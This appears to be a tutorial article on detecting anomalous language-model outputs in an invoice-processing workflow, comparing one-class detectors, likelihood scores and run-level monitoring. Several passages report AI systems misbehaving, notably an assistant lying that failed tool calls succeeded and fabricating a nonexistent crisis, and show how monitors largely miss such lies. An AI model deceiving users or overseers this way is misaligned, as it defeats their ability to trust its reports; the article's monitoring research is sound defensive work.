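# Detecting anomalous language-model outputs with a learned baseline of a workflow segment

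## What is a learned baseline of a workflow segment's outputs?

A learned baseline is a statistical estimate of what one part of an automated workflow, called a *workflow segment*, normally produces. The segment has one fixed job, done here by a language model (a program that generates text), and the operator logs all its inputs and outputs. A separate *audit model* learns the baseline from this log. It then scores each new output by how poorly it fits the baseline and flags the worst fits for checking.

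For example, a segment in a company's accounts department might receive 10,000 invoices a day and turn each one into a payment record. The record has fields for the supplier, dates, currency, line items, tax, total and bank account, plus a short note for the clerk who approves payments. Most of the records would be right, but in some the segment would misread a digit, drop a decimal point, or mention in the note a discount that the supplier never offered. A *bad output* is one that the operator would want stopped or corrected.

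### From log to flag

The operator first stores every invoice with the record that the segment made from it, which gives 300,000 pairs in a month. Nobody labels the pairs, and the operator assumes that nearly all are normal. The operator sets aside some of them, perhaps 20,000, as a *calibration set* and trains the audit model on the rest. Training a detector only on normal examples is called *one-class learning*. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for it in *Out of Context*, which is that anomalies are rare and hard to collect, and any used for training can't be used for testing.

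The trained audit model takes an invoice and a record and returns an *anomaly score*, a number that rises as the record fits the baseline less well. One natural choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the record. A record with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, and one in a million scores 13.8. The operator scores the calibration set and picks a *threshold*, such as the score that only 1% of those records exceed. The system then flags every new record that scores above the threshold.

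Suppose an invoice for €1,530.40 arrives from a paper supplier and the segment records the total as 153,040. The record has the right format, but in nearly all the training pairs the total matched a figure on the invoice, and this supplier has never billed more than a few thousand euros. The audit model therefore gives the record a very low probability, the score crosses the threshold, and the record goes to a clerk before payment.

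Such an estimate is feasible because the job is narrow. A general chatbot may get a request for a poem, a tax question and some broken code, and almost any coherent text is a normal reply to something. The invoice records share a dozen fields, most of which take few values or repeat something on the invoice. Even a currency that appears on 2% of invoices turns up 200 times a day. The note varies more, since the same remark has many correct wordings, and the baseline is probably weakest there. Interactions in a segment with one job are already more or less grouped. For systems with more varied traffic, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes grouping interactions into semantic classes, which requires the further assumption that everything within a class is equivalent.

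### Why the baseline has to depend on the invoice

An odd invoice properly yields an odd record. Write $x$ for the invoice and $y$ for the record. A baseline learned from the records alone estimates $p(y)$, how common a record is overall, and this mixes together what is normal for every kind of invoice:

$$p(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The audit model needs $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of this record given this invoice. Suppose 2% of invoices are in yen, the rest are in euros, and the segment copies the currency correctly 99% of the time. For a yen invoice, the correct entry, yen, has a probability of about 3% under $p(y)$ and 99% under $p(y \mid x)$. The wrong entry, euros, has a probability of about 97% under $p(y)$ and 1% under $p(y \mid x)$. An audit model without the invoice would therefore treat the correct record as suspicious and the wrong one as normal.

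Adding the invoice to the data does not solve this problem. The joint probability is $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, so a rare invoice lowers it however good the record is. Comparing the record with every kind of invoice and keeping the best match does not help either, because the wrong euro record matches euro invoices very well. Wilkinghoff and colleagues make this point in a more general form.

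Theirs is a position paper, but Hong, Liu and Hauskrecht (2017) provide some experimental support in *Detection of Abnormal Input-Output Associations*. They took two sets of about 2,000 tagged photographs each, flipped one tag on 1% of the images and tried to find the altered ones. Two standard outlier detectors did better when applied to the probabilities of the tags given the image than when applied to the images and tags combined. The errors were artificial and each image had only five or six yes-or-no tags, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't establish a detection rate for invoices.

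If the segment carries anything over from earlier invoices, the condition has to include that too. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats each response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt and all previous interactions.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that on one day 100 of the 10,000 records are bad, and the audit model does as follows ("normal" here means only "not bad"):

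| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Normal | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

- The *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are bad, is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- The *false-positive rate*, the share of normal outputs that the system flags, is 99 / 9,900, also 1%.
- *Recall*, the share of bad outputs that the system flags, is 60 / 100, or 60%.
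- *Precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is 60 / 159, or about 38%; it falls when the base rate falls, even if the audit model stays the same.

The counts are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and a base rate of 1% may be too low. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) evaluated an extractor that got 94% of fields right, and 91% in the line items. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that leading language models fail on 26% of fields in DocILE, an invoice benchmark with 55 fields. One wrong field can be enough to make a record bad. A log with that many mistakes also undermines the assumption that nearly all past outputs are normal, and the audit model will learn to treat some of the mistakes as normal.

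*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad output scores higher than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Unlike false-positive rate, recall and precision, it does not depend on the threshold the operator sets. The 100 bad records and 9,900 normal ones in the table make 990,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the bad record scores higher in 891,000 of them. The operator cannot predict recall at a false-positive rate of 1% from AUROC alone.

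*Beyond Logprobs* tested whether the extracting model's own confidence could replace a separate audit model. The average log-probability that the model gave to its own text separated right fields from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.705, and the confidence it stated in words did slightly worse, at 0.692. A model that receives a garbled scan can transcribe the garbled text with high confidence. This is a reason to use a separate audit model, though one that works from the same garbled text may well miss the same errors.

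### Unusual and bad are different things

Nothing in one-class training tells the audit model which outputs are bad. It measures how unusual an output is, and the operator hopes that the two go together. With invoices there are examples of every combination:

| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Not bad** | The paper supplier's monthly bill, copied correctly | A supplier's first credit note, with a negative total, copied correctly |
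| **Bad** | A total that leaves out the early-payment discount, as the segment has done with this supplier from the start | A total of €153,040 for an invoice of €1,530.40 |

The credit note is likely to be a false positive. Conditioning on the invoice reduces that likelihood, but the audit model was trained on few negative totals. The missing discount is worse for the operator because the error is part of the baseline. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag a large share of the ordinary records.

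Some bad outputs look ordinary in practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug put a web error page into the material for a routine digest. The language model turned the error text into an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist, and the system delivered it as an ordinary issue without any detector firing. A baseline of past digests might also have missed it if the style was right. An audit model that also took the input into account would at least have received an error page where there should have been news.

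### Rules, classifiers and judges

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists rule-based checks, trained classifiers and evaluation by a language model as separate ways to detect problems. They differ from a one-class baseline mainly in what someone must supply beforehand.

Someone has to think of a failure before they can write a fixed rule for it. Many of the rules for invoices are obvious, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives several: line items should sum to the subtotal, tax and total should reconcile, and the invoice date should precede the due date. Where such a rule applies, it is exact and takes little compute, so there is little reason to replace it with a probability. But these rules don't detect a wrong bank account. Wu's system had 827 automated governance checks, and a review of 15 incidents found that they had prevented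 none beforehand, while the checks in place afterwards blocked 87% of regressions. Wu studied only incidents in which all automated indicators had stayed green for a time, which nearly guarantees the zero, and the data come from one system that Wu also runs. The pattern is still what one would expect of rules that people write after something has gone wrong.

A classifier needs enough labelled failures to learn from. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on labelled failures with a one-class detector, which doesn't need them. The data were traces (step-by-step logs) of AI agents, systems in which language models decide which tools to call. On a stock-market assistant, the one-class detector reached 96.5% accuracy and the best classifier reached 98.0%. On a research-writing assistant, they reached 89.6%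 and 94.8%.

The one-class detector, which needs no labels, raised more false alarms than the classifier, even though the gap in accuracy was small. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 12 of 49 normal research-writing traces, compared with about 6 for the classifier, and about 9 of 271 normal stock-market traces, compared with 1. Accuracy is a poor guide to this difference because well over half of the test traces were anomalous, whereas nearly all records in the invoice segment are normal. Labels did much less to reduce missed anomalies. The one-class detector missed 16 of 438 stock-market anomalies, and the classifier missed 13 of those 16. The missed traces tended to be short detours whose measurements resembled those of normal traces.

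A language model used as a judge needs instructions but no history. With the invoice and the payment terms in its prompt, it could catch the missing discount, which the baseline cannot. A judge that gets only the answer, however, cannot tell that a value appears nowhere in the source document, as *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* notes. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) presents a related method that scores each field of a record separately and can explain a low score, for instance that the invoice date is 31 February, which does not exist. It assesses the output without comparing it to the segment's usual behavior. An operator can also combine the approaches. Google's detector for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, runs a light statistical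 pass over all traffic and has a language model examine only the unusual sessions.

### Where the idea comes from

The method descends from the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Labs in 1924 to monitor manufacturing. A control chart plots one measurement over time, with a centre line at the process mean and a limit on either side. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for a cause. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the chance of a false alarm as 0.0027 per point when the limits are three standard deviations from the mean and the data follow a normal distribution. At 10,000 points a day, that would be about 27 false alarms. Control limits show what is unusual for the process, which may have no connection with what the customer ordered, so a factory can stay within its limits while making parts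 of the wrong size.

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* applied the idea to computer security. Her system used a machine's audit records to build statistical profiles of each user's normal behavior, then reported departures from them. She treated abnormal use as a sign of possible intrusion because she explicitly hypothesized that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would use it abnormally. Xie's proposal for language models returns to the method used in factories and treats deployment as statistical process control. It defines a score for each interaction, estimates how the score behaves in normal times, and raises an alarm when the score departs from that behavior for long enough.

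Few studies directly test a learned baseline on the text outputs of a single segment, so much of the evidence comes from related problems. Studies of agent traces, like that of Pathak and colleagues, rely heavily on counts of steps and tools and much less on the text's content. Work on monitoring a model through its public interface, such as *A Distributional Framework*, compares whole distributions of responses from different dates. It is therefore more relevant to *drift*, a change over time in what the segment produces, than to any single record. Research on *out-of-distribution* text, meaning text unlikely to have come from the source of the baseline data, is closest to the scoring of single outputs. *Text-ADBench* (2025) describes a common method, in which a language model turns each text into a list of numbers and a standard outlier detector is run on the lists. The anomalies in this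 research are often texts on a different topic, which are much easier to detect than a payment record with one wrong digit.

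## How does the audit model score a single output?

The audit model first reduces an output to measurements, such as its length, its field values or a sequence of probabilities. It then computes how far these measurements are from those of past outputs. The choice of measurements matters at least as much as the distance formula, because no formula can detect an error that leaves the measurements unchanged.

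### What to measure

Length and format checks take the least computation. They count characters and line items, and test whether the record parses and whether each date looks like a date. They catch a record that breaks off halfway, a note that repeats one sentence forty times, or an apology where there should be a record. They are nearly useless against wrong content. For example, when the segment records €1,530.40 as 153,040, the total gets only one character shorter.

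An audit model that uses the field values can compare the total with the supplier's earlier totals. Amounts of money are usually skewed, so comparing their logarithms makes sense. If the natural logarithms of this supplier's totals have a standard deviation of 0.5, a total that is a hundred times too large is about nine standard deviations from the correct value. But if the segment swaps two digits and records €1,350.40, the total moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation, which is well within ordinary variation.

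Bank accounts have no order, so their score has to depend on how often each one has occurred. With raw counts, a new account would get a probability of zero and an infinite score. The usual remedy is to add one to the count of every possibility. If all 40 past records for a supplier have the same account, a different one then gets a probability of 1/42 and a score of 3.7. With three past records, it gets a probability of 1/5 and a score of 1.6. A wrong account is therefore hardest to detect for suppliers with a short history.

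The note to the clerk is free text, usually measured with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The models in *Text-ADBench* produce between 300 and 4,096 numbers per text. A note in the wrong language or on the wrong subject should have an embedding far from those of past notes. A note that mentions a discount the supplier never offered probably won't, because many correct notes mention discounts.

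A language model fitted to past outputs can also give a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. This is the most detailed measurement, since one wrong digit can have a very low probability, but it is sensitive to every harmless choice of wording.

Taking all these measurements from the record alone leads to the problem of the yen invoice, so it helps to also measure how the record relates to the invoice. For example, an operator can measure the share of the record's numbers that also appear on the invoice, or the probability that a language model assigns to the record when given the invoice in its prompt. The share of matching numbers falls when the segment invents a discount, but stays the same when the segment copies the subtotal into the total field, because both figures are on the invoice.

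### Distance from the average

Suppose the audit model has a list of measurements $z$ for a new output. *Mahalanobis distance* compares it with the mean $\mu$ of past outputs and takes account of how the measurements normally vary together, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes:

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Take two measurements, the length of the invoice, $a$, and the length of the record, $b$. The operator standardizes both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Long invoices usually produce long records, and the correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

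$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

For example, a long invoice with a long record might lie at (2, 2), and an equally long invoice with a very short record at (2, −2). Both points are 2.8 from the mean in a straight line, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary pairs have a squared distance below 9.2. The audit model therefore passes the long record and flags the short one, where the segment has probably dropped most of the line items.

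The same formula can be rearranged to separate the invoice from the record:

$$d^2 = a^2 + \frac{(b - 0.8a)^2}{0.36}$$

Here $a^2$ is how unusual the invoice is, and the other term is how unusual the record is for an invoice of that length. The invoice contributes 4 at both points, while the record contributes 0.4 at one and 36 at the other. An operator who wants to judge the record given the invoice can drop $a^2$. This matters when the invoice is unusual. If an invoice is 3.5 standard deviations longer than average and its record has exactly the expected length for that invoice, the full squared distance is 12.25. The full score would flag the pair, although nothing is wrong with the record.

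Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal outputs form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the segment produces two very different kinds of note, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange text near the mean would be scored as normal. The method also needs plenty of data when $z$ is an embedding, because with 1,536 numbers per text, the covariance matrix has about 1.2 million distinct entries. Once the operator has estimated the matrix, scoring a record takes very little compute.

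Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, use a relative form as well. It subtracts the distance to a second distribution, which they fit to a large and varied collection of text:

$$d^2_{\text{rel}}(z) = d^2(z;\mu,\Sigma) - d^2(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

Some features vary a lot in all writing and are weak evidence of whether a text belongs to this segment. A text that is unusual in such a feature is far from both averages, so the subtraction cancels much of the distance. A positive score means that the text fits general writing better than it fits the segment. The operator needs background text to compute the score, but no labelled anomalies.

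### Neighbours, trees and boundaries

The distance to the *k-th nearest neighbour* does not assume any particular shape. The audit model stores the measurements of all past outputs, sorts them by distance from the new one, and returns the distance to number $k$:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

*Text-ADBench* uses $k = 3$. The assumption is that normal outputs have close neighbours and bad ones do not. The main drawback is storage. Embeddings of 1,536 numbers for each of 280,000 past records take up about 1.7 gigabytes, and every new record requires a search through them. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions, because all points tend to be about equally far apart.

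The method can fail badly when the log contains repeated mistakes. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) left the anomalies, about 3% of the texts, in the detectors' training data. On text messages where spam was the anomaly, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.23 with one of OpenAI's embedding models, far worse than guessing. Another detector reached 0.63 with the same embeddings. Spam messages resemble one another, so the nearest neighbours of a spam message were probably more spam. A log that contains the same mistake a hundred times would create the same problem, unless $k$ is larger than a hundred.

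An *isolation forest* counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an output from the others. Each tree starts with a random sample of past outputs, often 256. The algorithm picks one measurement at random, cuts at a random value between the sample's lowest and highest, and repeats this within each part. A new output then follows the cuts down the tree until it reaches the end of a branch. If $h(z)$ is the number of cuts it passes, and $c(n)$ the average number for a sample of size $n$, the score is

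$$s(z) = 2^{-\overline{h(z)}/c(n)}$$

where the bar denotes the average over all trees. For a sample of 256, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. An output that needs that many cuts scores 0.5, and one that is alone after four scores 0.76. The method is fast, and the operator can mix euros, dates and character counts without rescaling them. But each cut uses only one measurement, so it works best when an anomaly is extreme in some single measurement. That is plausible for field values and much less so for embeddings, where one number out of 1,536 means very little.

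A *one-class support vector machine* (SVM) draws a boundary around past outputs. It starts from a measure of similarity between two outputs, usually $K(z,z') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert z-z' \rVert^2)$, which is 1 when they have the same measurements and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score is

$$s(z) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i K(z_i, z)$$

so an output scores high when it is unlike the past outputs $z_i$ that have large weights $\alpha_i$. Training chooses the weights and the offset $\rho$ to make the boundary tight, while leaving at most a chosen share of the training outputs outside it. The boundary can have almost any shape, which makes the result sensitive to $\gamma$, and the operator has no anomalies with which to tune it. Training is expensive too. There are 39 billion pairs among 280,000 records, so in practice the operator would train on a sample.

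*Deep SVDD* (support vector data description) trains a neural network $\phi_\theta$ to place all normal outputs close to one point $c$. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi_\theta(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is a training output, and it scores a new output by its squared distance to $c$. The hope is that the network learns what normal outputs have in common and that a bad output lacks some of it. A network that sends every possible text to $c$ would also have a loss of zero and would detect nothing, so the design has to rule that out, for instance by removing the network's constant terms. Of the methods so far, this one needs the most data and compute.

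### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses the measurements to a shorter list and then tries to restore them. After training on normal outputs only, it should restore those well and others badly, so the score is the error:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - g(f(z)) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ compresses and $g$ restores. The assumption is that normal outputs vary in only a few ways, even if there are many measurements.

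Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear version of an autoencoder and is easy to try on the two lengths. Because the lengths rise and fall together, PCA with one component keeps only the position along the diagonal from short-short to long-long. It restores (2, 2) with an error of 0 and turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), with an error of 8. Like Mahalanobis distance, it ranks (2, −2) as more anomalous. But PCA would also restore (20, 20) exactly, even though an invoice and a record of that length would be absurd and the point's squared Mahalanobis distance is 444. A high-capacity autoencoder can have a similar weakness, since it may learn to restore outputs unlike any in its training data.

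### Negative log-likelihood

A language model fitted to past pairs of invoices and records gives the probability of a whole record as a product over its tokens. The score is therefore a sum:

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Long records have larger sums, so many studies divide by the number of tokens $T$. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this average. This score needs no separate choice of features and takes the invoice into account directly. The cost is that the operator has to fine-tune a language model and run it on every invoice and record.

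Averaging token scores can hide a small error. Suppose a record has 60 tokens, of which 59 have a probability of 0.99 and one wrong digit has a probability of 0.0001. Its scores, the negative log probabilities, sum to 9.8. A normal record of the same length with a chatty note, in which each token has a probability of 0.8, sums to 13.4. The normal record therefore looks more anomalous by either sum or average. The largest single-token score does separate them, at 9.2 against 0.2, though a real note would also contain a few high-scoring words. Scoring the fields separately from the note probably works better, since nearly every token of a correct field should have a probability close to 1.

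In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observed this dilution in conversations with an AI assistant. Perplexity worked fairly well on extreme flattery, where many of the words were unusual, but badly when the assistant lied about a call to a software tool, because only a few tokens in a long conversation were odd. They computed perplexity over the whole conversation, including the user's messages, so an unusual request raises the score even if the reply is fine.

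### Why unlikely and anomalous are different

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know? (2018)* showed that the likelihoods of deep generative models can't identify the training set or inputs like it. Until then, it had seemed natural to assume that a good enough probability model would give low probabilities to anything unlike its training data. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. The models seemed to have learned low-level pixel statistics more than what the pictures showed.

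Two explanations followed in 2019. According to *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), likelihood depends strongly on how complex an input is, and simple images get high likelihoods whatever they depict. The paper corrects the score with an estimate of complexity. The corrected score amounts to a likelihood ratio, which compares an input's probability under the model of normal data with its probability under a general model. The relative Mahalanobis distance uses the same idea.

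Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the most probable inputs need not be typical ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its negative log-likelihood is 10.5, compared with 32.5 for a sequence with ten tails, the expected number. Yet 100 heads would turn up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Ten tails is a far more common result because about 17 trillion sequences have ten tails and only one has none. A detector that looks for low likelihood would rate 100 heads as the most normal result possible.

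Their test therefore flags an input whose likelihood is far from the usual value, including one that is much too high. It detected several of the difficult image cases. This could be useful for the notes in the invoice segment, since a bland stock phrase in place of a real note would have a suspiciously high likelihood. It is less clear whether it would help with the fields, because a very predictable record may just come from a very simple invoice, so the usual value would have to depend on the invoice.

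Ren and colleagues found the same failure in language models. They fine-tuned a summarizer on BBC articles, applied it to text from elsewhere, and used the perplexity of its summaries to tell the two apart. With articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, so summaries of the unfamiliar articles usually had lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC ones. Perplexity worked better on text that differed more, with an AUROC of 0.909 for Reddit stories and between 0.80 and 0.85 for chat dialogues. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Such stock phrases may have helped lower the perplexity, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

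A separate audit model might do better, because the summarizer in this experiment scored its own output, which it had selected for high probability. But an audit model fitted to the same kind of data may well assign high probability to the same phrases.

When Ren and colleagues replaced perplexity with the Mahalanobis distance of the summary's embedding, the AUROC on CNN and the Daily Mail rose from 0.424 to 0.944, and the relative form of the distance reached 0.958. In translation, however, the relative form's AUROC on legal texts was 0.355, worse than the plain distance's 0.482, possibly because those texts shared so much vocabulary with the training data. All these figures measure how well the detector identifies texts from unfamiliar sources, so a bad summary of an article from a familiar source, such as the BBC, would count as normal.

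### What averaging hides

Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a text's tokens to get one embedding per text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) argue in *AP-OOD* that averaging discards the information a detector needs. In their example, each text has two tokens, and each token's embedding has two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

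Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a list of numbers $w$, called a query, and gives more weight to tokens that match it:

$$\bar z_w = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\beta\, w^\top z_u)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ every token has the same weight and the result is the ordinary average. With a large $\beta$ the best match dominates. If $w$ is (1, 1), a normal text is then represented by its token near (1, 1), for which $w^\top \bar z_w$ is 2. In an anomalous text neither token matches, and the value is 0. The method does the same for all the tokens in the training data together, which gives a reference point $\mu_w$, and sums the squared differences over $M$ queries:

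$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^\top \bar z_{w_j} - w_j^\top \mu_{w_j}\right)^2$$

Training makes this distance small for normal texts. Setting all queries to zero would trivially achieve this, so training also penalizes short queries. The formula reduces to Mahalanobis distance when $\beta = 0$ and the number of queries equals the embedding dimension.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a summarizer for BBC articles and on an English-French translation model, with text from other sources as the anomalies. The following are average AUROCs for scores computed from the models' outputs:

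| Score | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Attention pooling (their method) | 0.96 | 0.77 |

They also report the share of anomalies missed when the threshold lets 95% of normal texts pass. For summaries, their method misses 16% and Deep SVDD, the best alternative, misses 32%. When they scored the articles instead of the summaries, the figures were 5% and 28%. In translation, even their method misses 70%, against 77% for perplexity. The 5% false-positive rate at this threshold would already mean around 500 flagged invoices a day, so none of the translation results would be much use at that volume.

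Perplexity is the worst score for summaries and one of the better ones for translations. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable outputs. An article has many good summaries, so a low probability often reflects a harmless choice, while a sentence has relatively few good translations. By this reasoning, negative log-likelihood should suit the payment record's fields, most of which have one right value, and embeddings should suit the note.

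Some of these numbers differ greatly from those of Ren and colleagues. For the Mahalanobis distance of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 and Hofmann and colleagues report 0.627. For the perplexity of translated IT texts, the respective figures are 0.343 and 0.913. The set-ups were similar, but Ren and colleagues fitted their summary baseline to 10,000 human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 training examples, and the translation models had very different amounts of training. Because perplexity went from worse than guessing to very good under such changes, an operator would have to test it on their own segment.

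### How the scores compare on text

*Text-ADBench*, in its 2026 revision, compares ten general-purpose detectors on 33 kinds of embedding and 12 datasets. The detectors learn from normal texts only. These are the average AUROCs for the methods described above:

| Detector | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One-class SVM | 0.75 | 0.90 |
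| Autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| PCA | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Isolation forest | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The simple methods do at least as well as the neural networks, so there is little reason to begin with Deep SVDD. The choice of embedding matters about as much as the choice of detector, or more. The results in the right-hand column are optimistic, however, because they use whichever embedding did best on the test data, and an operator without labelled anomalies can't choose an embedding that way. The embedding of a text's last token usually did better than the average over all its tokens, which fits the argument against averaging.

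The scores behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of anomaly. When normal texts were Wikipedia entries of one category and anomalies were entries of others, the nearest-neighbour score averaged between 0.84 and 0.95. When normal texts were positive film reviews and anomalies were negative ones, it averaged 0.57, and the other nine detectors were between 0.40 and 0.54. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Many combinations of embedding and detector exceeded 0.8 on spam, but they rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. The embeddings evidently capture a text's topic much better than what the text says about it. This is a serious limitation for the invoice segment, because a note telling the clerk to approve a payment has the same topic as one telling the clerk to reject it.

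*Text-ADBench* also tested language models that were given 100 normal texts in a prompt and asked to rate new ones. On the film reviews, one small model scored 0.73, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for the embedding-based detectors. Over all 12 datasets, the prompted models averaged 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the embedding-based detectors. These results suggest that the two approaches miss different anomalies. The prompted models had seven or eight billion parameters and rated ten texts at a time, and a current model would probably do better.

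### Machine text as the normal class

In most of these experiments, people wrote the normal texts, whereas the audit model's normal class is text from a language model. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) also used machine text as the normal class in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, but their purpose was to tell machine-written text from human text. They argue that human writing is too varied to treat as one class, so they model only machine text, with Deep SVDD and two other methods, and classify whatever doesn't fit as human.

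On DeepFake, a collection of human- and machine-written texts, the approach reached an AUROC of 0.983. At a threshold that classified 95% of one class correctly, it misclassified 8.9% of the other. The average distance between embeddings was 0.30 for two machine texts, 0.47 for two human texts, and 1.60 for a machine text and a human one.

This is mildly encouraging, since a compact normal class is easier to model, and the outputs of one segment should be even more compact. But the training also included a term intended to push human and machine text apart, so the method isn't purely one-class, and some of the separation may come from that term. The larger problem is that people wrote the anomalies, whereas a bad payment record comes from the same language model as the good ones and is likely to have the same style. An audit model of this kind might notice that somebody had replaced the segment's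 output with other text, but the result is weak evidence about whether it would notice a wrong total.

### Scoring bad outputs from the same kind of system

The anomalies of Feng and colleagues are closer to what an operator worries about, because they are cases of an AI assistant behaving badly. The researchers trained a safety classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They tested it on seven kinds of misbehavior that they had kept out of the training data, including lies about tool calls, insecure code and attempts to control the user. They then added an anomaly score to the classifier's output and measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%:

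| | Average of seven kinds | Lies about failed or missing tools | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| With both | 45.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

These results are for a model with nine billion parameters. The anomaly scores help on average, but they help least where the conversation looks most ordinary. When the assistant claims that a failed tool call succeeded, it writes a sentence that would be correct after a successful call, and nearly all such cases go unflagged. The figures measure what the scores add to a trained classifier, not the recall of an anomaly score by itself.

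How tokens were combined also mattered here. Mahalanobis distance used the classifier's internal representation of the last token. Replacing that with an average over all tokens reduced the recall of the combination from 44.8% to 39.3%, barely better than the classifier alone.

To check for false positives on harmless but unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, although the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. In the invoice segment, the first supplier to write in a new language could cause similar false positives, and adding a few checked examples might be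 enough to prevent most of them.

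## How does it judge a run of linked steps?

A workflow can go wrong even when every output looks fine. Suppose three more steps follow the invoice segment. One matches the payment record to a purchase order, one requests a manager's approval for any total over €5,000, and the last schedules the payment. A *run* is one complete execution of such a chain.

An invoice for €18,000 arrives. The segment copies it correctly, the next step finds the right purchase order, and the workflow then schedules the payment without asking the manager to approve it. The payment instruction is identical to one sent after an approval, so none of the scores for single outputs would flag it.

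The audit model can still detect the error if it scores each step given the invoice and the steps before it. The run's score is then its negative log-likelihood, computed over steps instead of tokens. Suppose 80% of invoices are under the limit and go straight from matching to payment. An audit model that receives only the names of the steps gives this payment a probability of 0.8, for a score of 0.2. If the model also receives the total, and only one in a thousand past invoices over €5,000 skipped the approval, the score is 6.9.

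A fixed rule would catch this failure better. The learned baseline is more useful for regularities that nobody wrote down, such as the supplier register lookup that the workflow has always made after a change of bank account.

### Predicting the next event

The idea comes from monitoring ordinary software. A program's log consists of messages built from a fixed set of templates, such as "Took * seconds to build instance", where the star stands for a number. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) trained a recurrent neural network on logs of normal operation to predict the next template from the previous ten. It flags a message if its template isn't among the nine most probable.

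In the main test, the network trained on 4,855 normal sessions from the logs of a distributed file system, which had 29 templates. It then flagged 833 of 553,366 other normal sessions (a false-positive rate of 0.15%) and missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal ones (a recall of 96%). Some of the anomalies were missing messages, much like the missing approval.

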